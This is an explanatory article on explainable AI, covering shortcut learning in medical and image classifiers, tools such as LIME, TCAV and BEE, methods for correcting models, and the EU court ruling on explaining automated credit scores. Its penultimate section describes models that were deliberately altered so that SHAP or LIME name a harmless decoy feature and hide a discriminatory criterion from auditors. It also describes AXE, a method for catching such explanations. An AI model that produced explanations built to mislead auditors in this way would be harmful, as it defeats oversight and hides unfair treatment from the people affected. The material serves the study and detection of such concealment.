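Newer tools can add a chosen disease to a real X-ray. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used one to test four existing models and found that adding one disease also raised the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but for most other conditions, 35–50% of the edits also unintentionally enlarged the heart, so some of the higher scores for heart problems may have been correct. Training a new model on the edited images reduced the effect of one disease on the predictions for others, but that model tended to miss a disease when another was present, because each edit was meant to add only one.

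Comparing groups of patients depends on accurate labels. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, and found that it performed only slightly better on X-rays with chest drains (AUC 0.840) than on those without (0.812). But when they looked at five images from patients without a collapsed lung, they found drains in three that the dataset listed as having none. Some shortcuts also have no visible sign to label. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can exploit subtle cues related to a patient's age, sex or race that people cannot readily see.

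According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), the EU AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices all stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Those aims do not specify how much a developer should rely on explanations and how much on testing. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues advise regulators to check that a device's test images resemble those it will be used on, and to compare its performance across cameras, lighting conditions and skin tones.

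Regulators could once check a device's criteria more directly. DeGrave describes a breast-screening system that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998, whose programmers had written rules for finding lines radiating from a common point and clusters of at least three bright spots. Developers of such systems could describe these rules in their applications for approval, whereas developers of a neural network have to discover its criteria after training.

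## Whether people can find an artefact they were not told about

Specialists in explanation methods found the horse tag and the X-ray markers, and they had the time and skill to test their suspicions. A hospital that receives a finished model and a few explanations is in a weaker position. An early study of people judging a model from explanations was encouraging. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and nearly all participants mentioned the snow after seeing explanations.

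### How LIME explains a prediction

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only a model's outputs and no access to its internals. For a picture, the program:

1. divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels
2. makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out
3. runs the model on every copy and records the output
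4. fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches are visible
5. shows the patches with the largest weights

In an invented example with only two patches, the copies of a husky picture might give these results:

| Snow | Head | Output for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.8 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.2 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.1 |

If a visible patch counts as 1 and a grey one as 0, the sum 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × head matches all four outputs, so LIME would highlight the snow. Real models rarely allow an exact fit, and LIME looks for the weights that make this error as small as possible:

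error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for copy z, g(z) is the weighted sum's prediction, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The result therefore describes the model's behaviour around one picture and may not hold elsewhere. A limit on the number of patches keeps the explanation short. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and LIME identified over 90% of those words on average. They also acknowledge that LIME's explanations can't capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches can't explain why, because the tint covers the whole image.

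### Wolves in the snow

The wolf classifier was trained on 20 hand-picked pictures of wolves and huskies. All the wolves had snow behind them, and none of the huskies did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. The classifier had got two wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the classifier's answers.

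| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The task was also easier than finding the horse tag, which caused no errors that would reveal it. Snow fills much of a picture, and both errors pointed to it, which is probably why 12 students had already mentioned it.

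A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues used a more realistic fault. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of websites about the two subjects. It relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the posts' headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts with that word were about atheism.

Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning read LIME's explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. The classifiers became considerably more accurate on the websites, and each worker took only 3.6 minutes per round on average. The workers hadn't been told which words were artefacts, but they could easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, whereas few people could judge a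 patch of an X-ray as easily.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

For *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In some of the training sets, they added an artefact to the pictures of one category: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those of children in the pre-puberty group had the tag.

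To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the artefact to pictures that lacked it and that the network had placed in other categories. A network counted as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the pictures to the linked category, and as normal if it moved less than 10% for every artefact and category.

They then asked three questions about each explanation method:

- **Known artefact:** when a picture contains the artefact, does the faulty network's explanation mark it?
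- **Unknown artefact:** when no picture contains the artefact, do the faulty network's explanations differ from a normal network's?
- **False alarm:** when a picture contains the artefact, does a normal network's explanation look like the faulty network's?

For heatmaps, they answered these questions by measuring visual similarity. They counted scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays. The known-artefact columns show how similar the heatmap is to an ideal one that marks only the artefact, so high scores are good. In the other two columns, low scores are good.

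| Method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm, tag | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was present, but they failed on the blur even when the researchers knew about it. They also gave false alarms, because heatmaps for normal networks often marked the tag too, much as heatmaps had marked uninformative watermarks on cats and dogs. Guided Backpropagation was best at marking the tag, but its heatmaps for faulty and normal networks were the most alike, which fits its earlier failure to respond to random weights.

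The figures for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. For three of the methods, the faulty network's heatmaps were only weakly similar to the normal network's, so they did differ. But a developer has only one network and can't make that comparison, so a slightly unusual heatmap of a hand gives them no reason to suspect a hospital tag.

### Concept scores and training-example rankings

Concept scores measure how strongly a category depends on something a person has named, such as "hospital tag". Adebayo and colleagues used a method called TCAV, which starts with a set of pictures that contain the concept and a set that don't. It records the activations of one layer's neurons for each picture and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights form a vector v, which points in the direction in which activations change when the concept is present. The network's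 sensitivity to the concept is then:

sensitivity = gradient of the category's score with respect to the activations · v

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the tag's direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient of the "pre-puberty" score is (2, 0.5). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9, so a small step in the tag's direction raises the score at a rate of 1.9 points per unit.

When the researchers tested the right concept, the scores revealed a network's reliance on the tag or the stripes, but not its reliance on the blur. Concept scores also caused fewer false alarms than heatmaps. However, someone has to think of a concept before it can be tested. Scores for medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ detectably between faulty and normal networks, so a developer who tested only those would have had no warning.

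One method, ACE, avoids this by cutting pictures into segments and using them as concepts. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The third type of explanation ranks the training examples by how much they influenced an output. It estimates how the network's error on a test picture would change if a given training picture were given more weight in training. If the test picture has a hospital tag and the most influential training pictures all have one too, the tag is a likely cause of the output. Again, this works only if the developer happens to choose a test picture with the artefact and notices what the training pictures have in common.

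### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge networks that recognise dog breeds. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training examples or only the network's predictions. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the network might rely on an artefact, but did not tell the others. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

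| Explanation | Normal, no hint | Faulty, no hint | Normal, hint | Faulty, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led people to reject the faulty network unless they were given a hint. Even then, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, and only when the artefact was visible. This result is much worse than the wolf study's, where only three of the 27 students still trusted the classifier after seeing explanations. But the groups differed in experience, since about half of the 200 participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. The participants also lacked the two revealing errors that guided the students.

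The explanations may still have had some effect. Without a hint, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 and the normal one a median of 4, while people without explanations gave both a median of 4. The researchers found the drop for the faulty network statistically significant. But a rating of 3 indicates doubt rather than rejection, and a one-point gap between medians is weak evidence. People who had a hint but no explanation rated the faulty network a point higher than the normal one.

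### Signals that a program can read and people can't

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity measures, because pure noise used in place of heatmaps scored 0.965 on the known-artefact measure, against 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity of almost zero for two random images, so the scores probably depend on how researchers prepare the heatmaps. That makes the scores hard to compare between studies.

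Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a second classifier. They tested a small square, a stripe and random noise as artefacts. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all of which recognised simple computer-drawn shapes. The second classifier was trained on the explanations of 140 of these networks and then classified each of the other 60 as faulty or not, using one explanation at a time. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations contained no usable evidence.

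On one collection of shapes, the second classifier was right 99–100% of the time using heatmaps from integrated gradients. On the other, it was right 72–83% of the time with heatmaps and 80–89% with influential training examples. In the first collection, it did almost as well on pictures without the artefact from categories unrelated to the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps from which a person could tell that the network was faulty.

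This puts part of the blame on the people reading the explanations, not only on the methods. A heatmap can contain evidence of a fault and still be useless to a developer who doesn't know what a faulty one looks like. But the second classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same fault, and no developer has such examples of an unknown artefact. To build such a detector, someone must already know the artefact well enough to plant it. The detector also shows only that a network is faulty, not why. The study therefore shows that the evidence exists, at least for simple shapes, but not how to find an artefact that nobody suspects.

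### Searching for shortcuts by name

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) introduces BEE, a method that tries to remove the need for a hint by proposing the concepts itself. BEE relies on models such as CLIP, which convert both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. The embedding of a picture of a fire truck ends up close to the embedding of the words "fire truck".

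BEE adds one layer to such a model, with a set of weights for each category. The weights for "fire truck" start as the embedding of those words. Training on labelled pictures then moves them towards anything that helps to predict the label, including artefacts. To find out where they have moved, BEE has a captioning program describe the training pictures and collects phrases from the captions. A language model and a dictionary remove phrases that name a category or something closely related. BEE ranks the remaining phrases for each category:

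score = similarity to this category's weights − lowest similarity to any category's weights

With invented numbers, "firemen" might have a similarity of 0.30 to the fire-truck weights and a lowest similarity of 0.05 to any other category's weights, giving a score of 0.25. For "street", the same two similarities might be 0.22 and 0.17, giving a score of only 0.05. Subtracting the lowest similarity lowers the scores of phrases that are about equally close to every category.

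BEE picked out "firemen" for a version of CLIP trained on ImageNet. To test this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen, and checked their contents by hand. The model recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", although none of those pictures contained one. Similarly, its accuracy on shrimp fell from 99.8% to 10.6% when they were next to a Bernese mountain dog, and it labelled 37.2% of those pictures "American lobster".

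The high rate of "fire truck" answers is better evidence than the drop in accuracy, because BEE had predicted that particular error, while adding any second subject to a picture could lower accuracy. Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on peafowl with firemen, with ResNet-50 recognising 30.1% of the birds and Swin-B 81.5%. This suggests that the link comes largely from the training pictures and not from CLIP.

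In medical notes, BEE found that the phrase "chest examination" was linked to the label "no finding". The classifier gave that label even to a sentence stating that the chest examination had found disease. When the phrase was added to every note in the dataset, the share of real findings that the classifier detected fell by only about 2%.

BEE can find only what the captions mention. If a picture's caption is just "an X-ray of a hand", BEE will never list a slightly blurred background. Some of the links it lists may also be reasonable. For waterbirds, the list includes "boat" and "lifeguard" but also "swimming", which some people would consider a good reason to call a bird a waterbird. Păduraru and colleagues tested their list on models, so it is not yet known whether developers would make better decisions with it.

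### Correcting the model afterwards

Finding a shortcut is useful only if somebody can then remove it or decides not to use the model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting an image classifier. Two of them do not use explanations:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each combination of category and artefact.
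- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations on which it does worst.

The other three do:

- P-ClArC finds the artefact's direction in the network's activations, as concept scores do, and sets every picture to the value typical of pictures without the artefact.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD generates counterfactual pictures that change the classifier's answer and has an expert judge them. If the correct answer has not really changed, the picture joins the training data with its original label.

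In the two-neuron example, a tagged picture with activations (3, 1) has a value of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3 in the tag's direction. If untagged pictures average 1, P-ClArC subtracts 2 × (0.8, 0.6) and passes on (1.4, −0.2). This also removes any useful information that lies in the same direction.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 800 training pictures, and as few as eight showed a combination that contradicted the shortcut. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four combinations for five of the nine versions they tested. The first four methods used information about which pictures contained the artefact.

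| Task and artefact | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; one hospital's colour tint | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
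| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The methods based on explanations generally did better, and CFKD came first in six of the nine versions. However, CFKD's "expert" was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. A human expert might do the job as well, but would have to judge thousands of pictures. DFR had to reuse pictures the classifier had already memorised, although DFR's developers recommend fresh ones. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be valuable.

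All of these methods except CFKD require labels showing which pictures contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy separated bright from dark backgrounds almost perfectly. For the watermark, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one of the small groups belonged there, and RR-ClArC's accuracy on that task fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. SpRAy produced no usable labels in four of the nine versions, including gender.

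Even the successes took many attempts. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They doubt that someone who didn't know the artefact could have got the same results. SpRAy also grouped some tissue pictures by a black bar and some portraits by background colour, which the researchers hadn't planned. They treated these groups as distractions, but a developer with no particular artefact in mind might have wanted to know about the black bar.

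Methods such as Group DRO cannot work when the training data contains no examples that contradict the shortcut. Păduraru and colleagues instead used BEE's list to penalise a model if a listed concept was closer to one category than to another. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 43.2% to 57.9% for birds and from 18.6% to 31.3% for offensive comments, but only from 9.6% to 10.4% for hair colour.

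Corrections are often partial, in part because networks don't store an artefact in a separate place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied a skin-cancer classifier trained on photographs in which coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions. They used heatmaps of individual neurons to find those that responded mainly to the patches. Many others responded to the patch in some photographs and to the lesion in others. When they added a patch to photographs of cancers, the network recognised only 37% of them. Disconnecting the neurons that responded mainly to patches raised this to 40%, retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 56%.

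## The customer who was refused a phone contract

Developers who find a shortcut can try to correct the model, but a customer whom it turns down can only dispute the result. To do that, she has to know what produced it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a company must tell her. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her not creditworthy.

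### The dispute in Vienna

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company still told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the existing information sufficient.

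CK then turned to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

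The Vienna court had reason to want such a check. The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that the right to receive information would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information. It asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, what the law required.

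### What the company has to explain

The case was decided under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that affect them significantly and that a computer makes without human involvement. The scoring company had not itself refused the contract, but the Court had ruled in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score counts as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

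On 27 February 2025, the Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use their separate GDPR right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

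An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. However, a company can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its model is complicated. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court presented as one acceptable option but did not require.

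If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The Court left CK's dispute for the Vienna court to decide, but its interpretation binds that court and any other national court that faces a similar issue.

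### Dividing 50 points between two factors

The Court's suggestion concerns changes in the data that would have changed the result. Many explanation programs instead report how much each item contributed to the score. An invented scoring rule shows the difference. On their own, late payments add 20 risk points and a short address history adds 10, but a customer with both gets 50. The company refuses anyone with 40 points or more, so it refuses her.

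The two factors together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and an attribution method has to divide that extra amount between them. One way is to use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group. This method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the amount each one adds.

| Order | Points from late payments | Points from address history | Total |
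|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Address history first | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 | 50 |

For any number of factors n, the Shapley value of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, and the second is the number of points that i adds to S. With two factors, that share is always one half.

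In the example, each factor gets its own points plus half of the extra 20. The equal split follows from Shapley's requirements for a fair division, one of which is that factors that contribute equally get equal shares. Nothing in the company's rule assigns half of the extra points to late payments.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies this idea to machine-learning models. Most trained models need a value for every feature, so the program can't simply leave one out. A common solution is to substitute values from a comparison group of customers and average the model's outputs, which makes the result depend on the group chosen.

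Suppose that nobody in the comparison group has late payments, but half have a short address history. Their average score is 5. Giving them all late payments would raise the average to 35, because half would then score 20 and half 50. Adding late payments first contributes 30 points, and the short address history adds the remaining 15. In the other order, the address history adds 5 and late payments add 40. Averaged over both orders, late payments contribute 35 points and the address history 10, instead of 30 and 20, although the customer and the scoring rule are the same. These contributions add up to 45, the difference between the customer's 50 points and the group's average of 5.

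The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so programs often estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

### What would have reversed the refusal

Without the late payments, the customer would have 10 points, and without the short address history she would have 20. Either change would have reversed the refusal, so each gives a true counterfactual explanation. She couldn't have worked out these scores from the Shapley values. Removing the late payments lowers her score by 40 points, but their Shapley value is 30. Removing the short address history lowers it by 30, but its Shapley value is 20.

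Shapley values don't even determine which changes would help. The table compares the original company with two others that also refuse customers at 40 points.

| Company | Late payments alone | Short address history alone | Both | Shapley values | Single changes that reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 50 | 30 and 20 | Either |
| B | 45 | 35 | 50 | 30 and 20 | Removing late payments |
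| C | 50 | 40 | 50 | 30 and 20 | None |

All three companies could send the customer the same Shapley values. At company B, a longer address history would not help her, because late payments alone still give her 45 points. Company C would accept her only if she fixed both problems.

The Shapley values can also change without changing which removals would reverse the refusal. If the original company gave 10 points for late payments alone and 20 for a short address history alone, the two factors' Shapley values would swap, but removing either factor would still reverse the refusal.

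Shapley values can be averaged over thousands of customers, so they suit someone who wants to know what drives a company's scores. Counterfactuals are more useful to a customer who wants to contest one refusal. If her record of late payments is wrong, she learns that correcting it would be enough to get the contract.

They are less reliable as advice about the future. Waiting lengthens an address history, but late payments may stay on record for years, so two changes that would be equally effective can differ greatly in how hard they are to make. The company may also change its scoring rule or cut-off before the customer applies again.

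### Choosing among true explanations

The company could truthfully blame the refusal on the late payments, the short address history, the extra 20 points for having both or the cut-off of 40. Changing any one of these would have reversed the decision. A company that expects a complaint might choose the late payments, which sound like the customer's own fault. Blaming the address history would invite more awkward questions, since young people and recent arrivals are likely to have a short one.

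The Court's ruling limits this freedom, because the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A letter that mentioned only the late payments would appear to fall short. The company's rule is simple enough to explain fully in three sentences. Late payments add 20 points and a short address history adds 10. Having both adds 50. The company refuses customers at 40 points. The Court's objection to complex formulas does not apply to a complete explanation this short.

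When a decision depends on dozens of factors, an explanation has to leave some out. A customer who wants to contest the decision needs the data the company held about her and the individual changes that would have reversed the result. If no single change would have reversed it, as at company C, she needs to know that too. Setting a rule in advance for what to disclose would also stop the company from choosing the most convenient explanation for each customer, the danger that Bordt and colleagues saw in disputes like this.

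The choice of explanation method adds to the problem. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four methods to a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. Gradients ranked a measure of family history as the most important factor, and SHAP ranked blood glucose first. SHAP also counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes.

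The four methods measure different things, so they can disagree without three of them being wrong. But a patient who received only one of these explanations couldn't tell from it that another method had reversed the role of body weight.

### Whether the refusal was fair

Changing a factor can reverse a refusal even if the factor isn't a fair reason for it. Suppose the scoring rule gave 10 points for being a woman instead of for having a short address history, with all the other numbers unchanged. The Shapley values would still be 30 and 20, and the counterfactual would still hold, since the company would have accepted a man with the same payment record. This would explain the refusal and also be evidence of discrimination.

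To justify the original refusal, the company would need evidence that customers with late payments and short address histories more often fail to pay. It would also have to defend a cut-off of 40 for a contract that costs only 10 euros a month. Neither the Shapley values nor the counterfactuals contain any of this evidence.

An explanation can still show the customer what to ask the company to justify. In the example, she would score 30 and get the contract without the extra 20 points, so she could ask why having both problems counts for so much more than the sum of the two. The Shapley values would not lead her to that question, because they divide the extra points between the factors, so she can't see them separately. Telling her that either problem alone would have been acceptable comes much closer to revealing the combined effect.

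### Whether the explanation has to be true

The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible account is not enough. If the company says it weighted all the data equally, but the score behind the refusal came from a different calculation, it has not explained that score. The Court of Justice applied this requirement to the conflict between CK's very good rating and the refusal. If the company had never shown her the profile it produced for the phone operator, she was entitled to see it. If the two results differed, the company also had to explain why.

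The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The Court did not grant her a general right to this. It noted that people can already check whether the personal data a company holds about them are correct. Verifying the scoring calculation may require trade secrets or other customers' data, which go to an authority or a court.

A company therefore has to tell the truth, but its customers often can't check whether it has. CK's case was unusual because people don't expect a very good rating to lead to a refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she might never have suspected anything.

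The judgment doesn't mention SHAP or any other explanation method, so it leaves open whether a post hoc approximation can count as the procedure actually applied. Counterfactuals are easier to check. An authority with access to the scoring system could remove the late payments from the customer's record, run the system again and see whether the refusal disappears. Checking a Shapley value takes many more runs and requires agreement on the comparison group. However, a counterfactual about late payments can pass this check even if the system also uses the customer's sex.

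### Detecting an explanation that hides a criterion

The owner of a model can make its explanations hide a criterion the model uses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that this is possible even when everyone can see the model's outputs, as long as auditors rely on post hoc explanations and don't inspect the model itself. It also cites a result suggesting that no efficient method can detect every case.

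Detection can still work in particular cases. Rawal and colleagues tested a method called AXE, which the same team had introduced in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). AXE starts from the idea that if an explanation names the right features, people who are alike in those features should usually get the same output. For each person in a dataset, the program:

1. takes the features that the explanation ranks highest
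2. finds the other people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone
3. predicts the person's output from the outputs the model gave those people
4. checks whether the prediction matches the model's actual output

The score is the share of people for whom the prediction matches the model's decision. An explanation that names an irrelevant feature groups people who have little in common on the features the model uses, so the predictions are often wrong.

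The researchers tried this on three public datasets, one about lending and two about criminal justice. They used models that each based decisions on a single protected feature. The lending model favoured men, and the others favoured white people. They had altered the models so that SHAP or LIME would name a harmless decoy feature instead. They then wrote competing explanations by hand, each naming one feature as important, and scored them.

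| Dataset | AXE score, explanation names the protected feature | AXE score, explanation names a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.990–1.000 | 0.680–0.690 |
| COMPAS | 0.956–0.992 | 0.731–0.761 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.955–1.000 | 0.755–0.765 |

AXE gave the true explanation the highest score in all ten combinations of dataset and altered model. Two older checks, which change a feature's value and measure the effect on the output, did less well. The check that changes the features an explanation marks as important failed in three of the ten combinations, and the one that changes the features marked as unimportant failed in seven.

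The result is clear, but the test was easy. Each model relied on one feature and each explanation named one, so the true explanation could predict almost every output. The decoys' low scores show that they were poor substitutes for the protected feature. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it, so a decoy that closely tracked the protected feature, as a postcode might track ethnic origin, could also get a high score.

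AXE can also misjudge an explanation when the model combines features. Suppose that out of 100 customers of the phone company, 28 have late payments, and ten of those 28 also have a short address history. The company refuses only those ten. If AXE can use only one feature, it might compare the refused customer with everyone else who has late payments. Most of them got a contract, so it would wrongly predict that she did too. It would then mark "late payments" as a poor explanation of her refusal, even though removing them would have reversed it. With both features, it would predict correctly. The number of features AXE uses therefore has to suit the model, and an outsider may not know how the model works.

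The method needs only the data and outputs for a reasonable number of real cases, not access to the model's internal workings. The Vienna expert's list of other customers' scores, together with the data used to calculate them, could provide those cases. CK might not be allowed to see other people's data, but under the Court's ruling an authority or a court could see it.

### Other rights to an explanation

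The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

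In a case like CK's, this request would go to the phone operator, which made the decision, rather than to the scoring company. Article 86 could also cover a refusal by an employee who had read the score, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automatic. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which leaves the GDPR as the main route for someone like CK. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and react to it, which would require more than a general description of the system.

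On a literal reading, people have had the right in Article 86 of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, when most of the act began to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself. The uses covered by Article 86 include creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. For these uses, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for the classification rules as 2 December 2027. Until then, people may struggle to show that a system is legally high-risk.

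The amended act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a phone operator that kept using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Older systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

American law on credit refusals is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant has to give the specific principal reasons and can't just say the applicant's score was too low. But the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. In the example, the customer could get a notice listing "payment history" and "length of residence" without learning that either problem alone would have been acceptable.

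## Doctors who were shown a biased model's reasons

A doctor may get an explanation while still deciding what to do, whereas a customer like CK gets one after the decision. US regulators have asked developers of medical AI to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, partly in the hope that clinicians will notice when the model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, and found no clear evidence that heatmaps protected clinicians from a biased model.

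### Nine patients with respiratory failure

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, meaning the lungs can no longer keep blood gases at safe levels. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting airway obstruction) had caused the respiratory failure.

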